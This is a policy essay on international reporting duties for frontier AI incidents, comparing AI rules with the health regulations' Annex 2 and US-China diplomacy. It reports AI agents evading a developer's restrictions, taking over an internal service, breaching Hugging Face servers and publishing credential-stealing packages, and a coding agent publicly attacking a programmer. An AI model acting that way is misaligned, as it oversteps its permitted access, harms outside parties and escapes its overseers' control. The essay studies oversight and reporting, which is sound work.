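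The EU has a more serious gap in how it covers testing before release. The AI Act applies to models on the EU market, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers models that a company is still developing or uses only internally. The prototype that did most of the damage in July was never meant for release. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released that model on 9 July, two days before the break-in began. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident under the Act, including the prototype's role. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI might have had no duty to report the incident to anyone in Europe.

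In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the Commission confirmed OpenAI filed no formal report. In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about their summer incidents, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews). The Office can therefore request information once it knows about an incident, but it may have to learn of the incident from the press.

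California may close part of its gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that an executive order asks state agencies to propose a wider definition that covers loss of control. It also reports that OpenAI now wants SB 53 strengthened.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

A wider definition could still miss important events. Gomez and colleagues studied this problem by designing their own escalation criteria, the tests that decide whether an incident needs international attention, and applying them to ten incidents. They started with 27 candidates from AI law, incident databases and fields such as finance and aviation, and ended with eight:

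1. AI was a cause of the incident.
2. No exclusion applies, such as one for military use.
3. The incident needs immediate escalation, because a model helped with a weapon of mass destruction, someone took a model's weights, or the developer lost control.
4. It shares a root cause with earlier incidents, in which case assessors judge them together.
5. It caused a recognised kind of harm, at level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale.
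6. Containing it requires international coordination.
7. Permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. It was a near miss that revealed a failure other systems or countries may share.

Assessors mark an incident "escalate" if it meets the third criterion or both the fifth and sixth. They mark an informative near miss "alert", which means sharing information or offering help, and discard everything else.

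| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers using Claude | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Sexualised deepfakes made with Grok | Escalate | Severe when counted together |
| Exposed database of an AI-agent platform | Alert | Near miss |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Severe when counted together |
| Coding agent that publicly attacked a programmer for rejecting its work | Alert | A warning sign without severe harm |
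| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a future school shooter | Discard | AI not a cause of the harm |
| Russian influence campaign using AI | Escalate | Shared pattern, cross-border and irreversible |
| Russian websites seeding chatbots' training data | Escalate | Shared pattern, cross-border and irreversible |

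Gomez and colleagues found four faults in existing laws. The first is that the duty to report begins only once harm is confirmed. If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer may detect the theft but not see what the thief does with them, so it may never learn that SB 53 required it to report.

Existing laws also treat each incident separately. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each image might rate as a modest harm, but together they were severe. EU rules already require banks to treat computer failures that share a root cause as a single incident.

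Some reporting thresholds are impractical. A developer cannot easily tell from its own data whether it has infringed any EU law that protects fundamental rights. California's numerical thresholds are clear, but so high that a breach could hurt 10,000 people without reaching them.

The last fault is treating a continuing harm as a single event. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. This harm did not happen on a particular day. Gomez and colleagues suggest reporting it when the rate rises well above its usual level, roughly as health officials monitor seasonal flu. Companies would first have to agree on what to count.

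These faults are visible in the wording of the laws, so the evidence for them doesn't depend much on the ten cases. The test results are weaker evidence, because the same people designed the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the answers. They acknowledge that other assessors might disagree. The deepfakes and the psychological harm scored only level 3 in each category of harm, below the official cut-off, and passed because the assessors considered the total harm severe. The results would be more convincing if officials from several countries applied the criteria separately and mostly agreed.

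Annex 2 of the IHR treats an unknown cause as a reason to call an outbreak unusual, and therefore to report it. The ricin case, in contrast, was discarded because AI's role in it was unknown. A warning system built this way would be weakest when investigators have little information about an incident.

### The July breach under both tests

The July breach shows that the answers to the four questions in Annex 2 depend heavily on who gives them and when. The table rewords the questions for AI and answers them on two dates. On 6 July, OpenAI's security staff were repairing an internal service that agents had taken over. By 20 July, the company had connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach.

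| Question | 6 July | 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| Is the impact on safety or security serious? | No, only an outage inside OpenAI | Arguable: no injuries, but agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes | Yes, OpenAI called it unprecedented |
| Is there a significant risk of spread to other countries? | Apparently not | Yes, agents had reached the internet and used accounts on several outside services |
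| Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict the product? | No | Probably not |
| Result (two yes answers require a report) | No report | Report |

The answers for 20 July are fairly robust. Someone who wanted to avoid a report could argue that the risk of further spread had passed because OpenAI had begun containing its agents that day. But it would then be harder to answer no to the first question, because Hugging Face hosts models and data for users worldwide.

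A report on 20 July would have achieved little, however, since OpenAI told the public the next day. A report on 6 July, five days before the break-in, would have been much more useful. The third answer for that date is "apparently not" only because the people handling the outage did not realise how much the agents had been communicating. Another team had seen agents reach the internet in May. Anyone who knew both facts should have answered yes to the third question, bringing the number of yes answers to two.

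The eight criteria give a less certain result.

| Criterion | Answer on 20 July | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI as a cause | Yes | Little doubt, once OpenAI had checked its records |
| 2. Exclusions | None | A government that exempts testing before release would discard the case here |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Probably yes | Whether OpenAI "lost control" of agents it could still shut down |
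| 4. Shared cause | Yes | How far back to look; agents had misused the same software in May |
| 5. Severe harm | Probably no | Whether to score the theft itself or what it could have led to |
| 6. International coordination | Probably no | Two companies contained it, but others had to be warned |
| 7. Irreversible harm abroad | None known | Whether copied data counts as permanent damage |
| 8. Near miss | Yes | Little doubt, since other companies use the same software |

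The result is "escalate" if OpenAI lost control and "alert" if it did not. The agents evaded OpenAI's restrictions for days without its security team noticing, which looks like a loss of control in any ordinary sense. But OpenAI could stop them as soon as it understood what was happening. Any international rule that uses the phrase "loss of control" would need to define it, perhaps as a model acting outside its permitted environment for any length of time.

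The fourth criterion is the most useful addition to Annex 2. Under it, staff on 6 July would have had to look for earlier incidents involving the same software, and so would have found what their colleagues had seen in May.

### Choices the health record suggests

An AI rule could follow Annex 2 and combine questions with a list of events that always require a report. LawAI proposes that California list events a developer can observe, including theft of unreleased weights, a model getting around its developer's controls, and a cyberattack that a model carries out by itself, whether or not any harm results. A list leaves less room for argument than questions do, but lists go out of date, and "getting around controls" might cover thousands of trivial episodes. A sensible version would list only a few events, use questions for everything else, and let regulators update the list without new legislation.

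Near misses are more contentious. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires companies to report them, although aviation has long investigated them without assigning blame. Some reports would be false alarms, and a developer that looks hard for problems could seem more dangerous than a careless one because it would report more near misses. Still, AI near misses may be the only warnings before serious harm. It would probably be enough for developers to report all significant near misses to a national authority, which would tell other countries only about failures that might also happen there.

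Outsiders' reports deserve at least as much attention as developers' duty to report, since outsiders have often been the first to reveal both outbreaks and AI incidents. California already lets members of the public contact its emergency office about catastrophic risks, according to CalMatters (2025). An international body could go further and have the power to verify reports, as WHO does. Competitors and pranksters could submit false reports, but WHO handles the same problem by checking reports privately before it tells everyone.

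#### Protection and secrecy

Employees often know about incidents first, and they need protection from being fired for reporting them. California's SB 53 bans retaliation against those who report catastrophic risks and requires anonymous internal reporting channels, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* argues that late changes to the bill weakened these protections.

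Companies that report incidents also need some protection. In the EU, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests going further with a "safe harbor" like the one in aviation, which protects people who report incidents from sanctions. A broad version would let a reckless developer escape punishment by reporting the incident. A narrower one could stop regulators from using the report as evidence but let them punish the conduct if they can prove it in other ways.

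When South Africa promptly reported Omicron, other countries imposed travel bans on it. If governments blocked a country's AI products whenever it reported an incident, that country would soon have a reason to stop reporting. A treaty could include a provision for governments to justify such restrictions, though the IHR's similar provision for travel bans has had little success.

New York exempts incident reports from its public-records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), and Californians get only an annual summary. Some secrecy is justified, as WHO's old practice of publishing every notified case showed. A detailed report on an unrepaired software flaw would also help attackers. But if reports stay secret forever, the public cannot tell whether the regulator acted on them. Publishing reports after a fixed delay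 would largely address both concerns.

Secrecy can also keep a warning from the people who need it. California may share reports with the federal government but not with other developers exposed to the same failure. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have a private agreement to share information about flaws and threats, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found few details of how they use it.

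#### A graded alarm

WHO's yes-or-no alarm encouraged hesitation. An AI body could avoid this by starting with at least two levels, such as "alert" and "escalate". At the alert level, it might ask companies to check for a particular flaw, and at the higher level, it might ask governments to consult within a day. People might learn to ignore alerts, but that seems less dangerous than hesitation, as long as each alert includes a specific request.

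### Facts that start inside a company

In an AI incident, unlike an outbreak, a private company usually has the first facts. It has commercial reasons to keep quiet and may be the only party able to interpret those facts. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry". The developer can see the dangerous event but often not the harm, and the people who see the harm may not know that a model caused it.

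A treaty that required states to share what they know would therefore do little by itself. Each state would also have to commit to a national law that requires developers to report incidents, covers models they use only internally, and names an office to receive the reports. These laws would serve the same purpose as the core capacities in the IHR, but they would cost far less than a network of laboratories, and only countries with frontier developers would need the full version.

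The national deadline matters as much as the international one. OpenAI's staff found on 5 July that agents had taken over the internal service. If that had been reportable, a 72-hour limit would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the break-in. California's 15-day limit would have allowed OpenAI to wait until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

The United States has an additional problem because the federal government would sign the treaty, but the reports would go to state offices in California, New York and Illinois. Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws restrict sharing what developers disclose about their internal use of models. Without a federal law, the government could miss a 24-hour deadline because nobody had told it about the incident.

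The EU already offers a partial way around this, though it falls short of a worldwide system. Its AI Act applies to any company that sells a frontier model in Europe, so the AI Office can learn of an American incident that no American law covers. The Act also lets the EU share confidential information with countries that have suitable agreements with it.

AI reporting could be stronger than health reporting in one respect, because a national regulator can compel a company within its borders to hand over records, while WHO cannot enter a country without its consent. So far the laws make little use of this power. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) notes that the state laws do not specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence companies must keep. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the EU does not require an independent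 investigation either.

None of this works well for models that anyone can download. Their developers cannot see what users do with them, so reports would have to come from victims and security researchers.

### Trade secrets, security and too many reports

Companies worry that reports would reveal how their models work, but a first warning needs to include very little of that information. According to LawAI, a developer in California has to give only the date and a brief account of what happened, explain why the law covers the incident, and mention any internal use of the model. Such a report may be too thin to act on, though. The EU's separate rules for high-risk AI products allow an incomplete first report and a full one later (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Under an international rule, other countries could get the short report while the full one stays with the national regulator.

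The security objection is harder to answer. A report that a model can break out of a certain kind of test environment would also reveal the model's capability to rivals, and an international database of unrepaired flaws would be an obvious target for spies. Withholding technical details until the flaws are repaired would make them harder to exploit, but the reports would still reveal what the models can do. Governments will also want to exempt military systems, much as they did in the 1986 nuclear convention, which lets each state decide whether to report accidents with weapons. Such an exemption would be a real loss, but the rule could still cover most of the incidents known so far, which happened in commercial laboratories.

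California's emergency office argues that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Reason Foundation, in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, prefers rules built around demonstrated risks to rules about hypothetical ones. The volume of reports is a fair concern. If developers sent the Commission's AI safety unit 20,000 incidents, each of its roughly 40 staff would have about 500 to read and could easily miss a serious one.

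But most of those incidents would not need separate reports. Developers could group incidents with the same cause, as European banks do, and report minor ones in a quarterly summary. Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping rapid reports for the most severe incidents. A narrow law also makes it harder to know which risks are real, because companies keep the evidence. Regulators could begin with a broad duty and, after a year or two, drop the categories that prove useless.

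## Whether the leading AI powers would accept binding rules

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but no international rule written for frontier models binds either country. Most frontier developers are in these two countries, so a worldwide duty to report incidents would achieve little if both stayed out. Many other governments want stronger rules and have said so more openly since the incidents of summer 2026.

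### The September call and the Paris declaration

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September, refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission. This evidently means the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents, so the breach contributed to a joint response from governments in about ten weeks. The leaders who signed asked for three things:

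- Companies should have to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The call is not binding, and its most ambitious request is only to explore an idea. It also does not define the thresholds. According to a UK government press release, 27 nations had already agreed at the 2024 Seoul summit to develop shared thresholds.

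Leaders and ministers from 20 countries had signed the text when Finland published it, along with the president of the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Few of the signatories have a frontier developer of their own, so they give up less by calling for strict rules than the countries that did not sign would.

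France hosted a narrower effort on 9 November. Six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada. They promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings. According to Teige (2026), in *Finland’s AI Safety Push*, they also pledged to share warnings about serious incidents.

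The Paris declaration is unusual because leading American developers signed it while their government did not. But it is voluntary, and its first signatories did not include Google, Meta or any Chinese company. The companies that signed promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which commits them to little in countries whose authorities have set few.

### What the United Nations can decide

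In 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI, a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue. Neither can make rules.

| UN body | What it did on AI in 2026 | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Reported on risks and benefits before the July meeting | Assesses evidence, but does not prescribe policy |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July | Nothing binding; its co-chairs summarise the discussion |
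| General Assembly | Heard world leaders' speeches in September | Can open treaty talks by majority vote, but cannot make a state join |
| Security Council | Heard from AI company leaders on 23 September | Can bind every state, unless a permanent member vetoes |

The Dialogue met a few days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Its Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, said frontier developers are basically concentrated in two countries, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). Developing countries in particular worry that they will fall behind and never catch up. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, said science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

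By September the panel was warning that safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules. Two days later Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. They called for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

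A worldwide AI rule would have to start as a treaty, though the UN Security Council is a partial exception. In 2004 it required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. It could in principle require states to report AI incidents in the same way. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution, so the Council could speed up a deal among them but not replace one.

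### The American, Chinese and British positions

Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that at the end of that week he said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he opposed global rules again at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November.

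Trump's stated reason is that new guardrails could cause the United States to lose its lead. This is a serious argument against limits on what companies may build, but a weak one against a duty to warn, which would not slow companies much. The administration may fear that a small duty would grow into a larger one. Its withdrawal from WHO also suggests that it distrusts even international bodies that cannot compel it to act.

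China sounds more willing. Xi Jinping has called for AI to stay under human control and for the two countries to coordinate on safety. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. But China did not sign the September call, even though it also says that AI must remain under human control. One possible reason is that China objects to outside inspection of model weights. Chatham House treats this objection as a barrier to any enforceable agreement.

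China also risks little by supporting global rules while the United States is certain to block them. Its support would be more convincing if it accepted a rule that exposed its own developers' failures, and its handling of the early records from Wuhan gives some reason to doubt that it would.

Britain did not sign the call either, but Stanciuc reports that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement on AI during the coming British presidency of the G20. The G20 is a sensible place to try because it includes the United States, China, the EU, India and Japan, and it coordinated the response to the 2008 financial crisis. But it cannot make law, and it works by consensus, so Trump could block a text there as easily as anywhere else.

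### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, which signed neither document, have made the most concrete progress. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold the next round of talks in November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

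*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions. The White House wrote of "SI incidents" (SI is short for "super intelligence"), while the Chinese government wrote of "AI incidents". The difference is probably just stylistic, because Trump dislikes the term AI and uses SI for the same technology. But the two governments would still need to agree on which incidents deserve a call.

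Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the United States and China would alert each other to serious incidents and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

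The IHR settle such matters in advance for outbreaks. Without a federal reporting law, Washington might also have nothing to pass on to Beijing.

A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". That seems right, since officials who have never spoken are unlikely to admit a mistake in their first conversation.

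Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", which is a very vague phrase. They discussed superintelligence without defining it specifically. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China.

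The next day Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than Xi's 2024 understanding with Joe Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither is a treaty or provides for checks.

### The treaties nearest to hand

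The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed that day, but the treaty binds a signatory only once it ratifies. China took no part in the negotiations.

The convention requires states to make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it would do little about frontier incidents. States can choose how to deal with private companies, and they do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect national security. It also exempts most research on systems not yet available for use. Parties are to exchange useful information about AI's effects, but the convention does not set a deadline or define which incidents must be reported.

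#### Autonomous weapons

The other candidate is a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. Midway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding treaty, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 as supporting one or being open to negotiating one.

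That was a large majority of the convention's 128 parties, but they decide by consensus. Russia argued that the existing laws of war are enough, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. The conference gave a group of government experts until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument. States will decide whether it should be binding only after it is drafted.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" while admitting that the glass might be half empty, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Her optimism has some basis, since governments now have a deadline and a text to work on. But the day after Bessent announced the agreement on human involvement, the United States declined to open binding negotiations. It accepts something close to the principle but refuses to make it legally binding.

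Requiring consensus does not always prevent a ban. In 1995 the same convention's members outlawed lasers designed to blind people, before armies had used them widely, and the United States and China both joined the ban. However, few armies badly wanted blinding lasers, while many want autonomous drones.

Supporters could also leave the consensus forum and write a treaty among themselves, as governments did with landmines in 1997. The United States, China and Russia never joined that treaty, but it still mattered because dozens of smaller armies used mines. A treaty on frontier models without the United States and China would leave out most of the companies it was meant to control.

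Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026) that technology leaders' warnings about AI demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. The Geneva result suggests that the main obstacle is political, since any rules lawyers draft would still need the consent of the states they would bind.

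### The five conditions applied to AI

The five conditions that some scholars drew from nuclear accidents and the ozone treaty lead to different conclusions for different rules. The ratings below are rough judgements for December 2026.

| Condition | For a duty to warn other states | For limits on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Capable institution | Weak | Weak |
| Clear attribution | Partly met | Partly met |
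| Cross-border harm | Small so far | Small so far |
| Political alignment | Partly met | Not met |
| Available solutions | Largely met | Not met |

Chatham House finds that no existing international body looks well suited to managing a global AI crisis. If one happened tomorrow, governments would first have to agree on a forum for discussing it. The UN panel has scientists but no treaty drafters or inspectors. National AI safety institutes can test models, but they answer to their own governments.

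Attribution has gone better than many people expected. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face breach to its own agents within about a week. Tracing a breach would be much harder if the developer were in a country that refused to cooperate with investigators. Rival governments might also reject each other's evidence, as they have over the origin of COVID-19.

**Cross-border harm.** The incidents of 2026 crossed borders easily, but the damage was small and fell mostly on companies. No group of governments has suffered enough from the same AI failure to need a rule urgently. This condition could change faster than any of the others, because a serious enough incident would probably create that need immediately.

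Whether the United States and China would agree to a rule depends heavily on what kind of rule it is. Both governments have said they want to hear about serious incidents, so their interests overlap on warnings. But each also hopes to gain from having the better models, so their interests diverge on limits. Chatham House reports that China's AI investment was set to reach $98 billion in 2025, compared with $110 billion of private investment in the United States. Neither government will readily restrict spending on that scale unless it is sure the other is doing the same.

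Negotiators could draft a short agreement on warnings in weeks, using existing reporting laws and Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations as models. But there is no accepted way to verify a limit on AI training or capability without inspecting what companies and governments most want to hide.

The conditions are fairly favorable for a duty to warn but quite unfavorable for any stronger obligation. A crisis would meet the condition of cross-border harm, but it would not provide an institution or a method of verification.

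### Few states, but rivals

A dangerous virus can appear in any country, so the IHR need nearly every state to take part. Frontier models currently come mostly from two countries, which should make agreement easier, since two governments can negotiate without waiting for 128 parties to reach consensus.

The Cold War offers a good precedent for binding rules between rival powers. In July 1963, after ten days of talks in Moscow, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Years of earlier negotiations had stalled, largely over inspections. The three governments avoided that dispute by leaving out underground tests, which they could not reliably detect from outside the testing country. An AI agreement could likewise begin with rules whose observance each side can check for itself.

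Rivals have also accepted a duty to warn each other. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. The agreement took effect when they signed it, without the two-thirds vote that a treaty needs in the US Senate. An American president could probably commit to sharing AI warnings without a Senate vote as well, although Congress would still have to require companies to report.

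But rivalry is a bigger obstacle in AI than in health. Nobody gains much from a neighbour's outbreak, whereas when one country reports that a model escaped its controls, its rival also learns what the model can do. The same systems write software, find security flaws and help armies choose targets. WHO can carry on when one large member leaves, but an AI agreement has only two essential parties. Either can stop it by refusing, and there may be nobody with enough influence to change that party's mind.

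Other governments have some influence through their markets. Aguirre wants every country to exclude AI companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. A small country would mostly hurt itself by doing this, but American developers could not easily give up the EU market. The EU's rules already apply to American companies that sell there. European leaders have been reluctant to go further, partly because they fear American retaliation.

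The number of essential parties may also not stay small. As computing gets cheaper and capable models spread, more countries will have developers whose mistakes could harm others. An agreement between two governments would then look as incomplete as the 1963 treaty did when France and China went on testing. This is a reason to start with two parties but write the text so that others can join.

Having few parties seems to make it easier to agree on sharing warnings, because both sides benefit and neither has to open its laboratories. For limits on frontier models, the rivalry between the parties probably matters more than their small number. The most likely agreement in the next two years is therefore a modest bilateral one, and even that could fail over something unrelated. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, China suspended climate talks and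 several military contacts with the United States. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new chip restrictions to test the current détente.

### What would show acceptance or refusal

Statements at summits are weak evidence that the leading AI powers would accept binding rules, because leaders can praise human control without giving anything up. Decisions that require a government to make sacrifices would be stronger evidence.

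| What to watch | Sign of acceptance | Sign of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The US–China incident channel | Both sides name contacts, agree on a threshold and a deadline, and practise using it | A serious incident reaches the other government through the news |
| US federal law from 2027 | A duty to report that covers models used only inside a company | A federal law that cancels state reporting duties without replacing them |
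| Britain's G20 presidency | Treaty talks with a deadline, and both powers at the table | A declaration of principles, or no text |
| Autonomous-weapons talks to 2028 | A binding protocol that the United States and China support | Voluntary guidance, or another extension |
| Verification | Either power lets outsiders check even one narrow claim about a model | Both insist that national assurances are enough |

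If an American or Chinese laboratory lost control of a model and its government told the other before journalists found out, that would be better evidence of the government's willingness to accept binding rules than any number of signed agreements. Outsiders might not hear of such an alert for years, so the two governments should agree to publish at least the number of alerts and how long each took.
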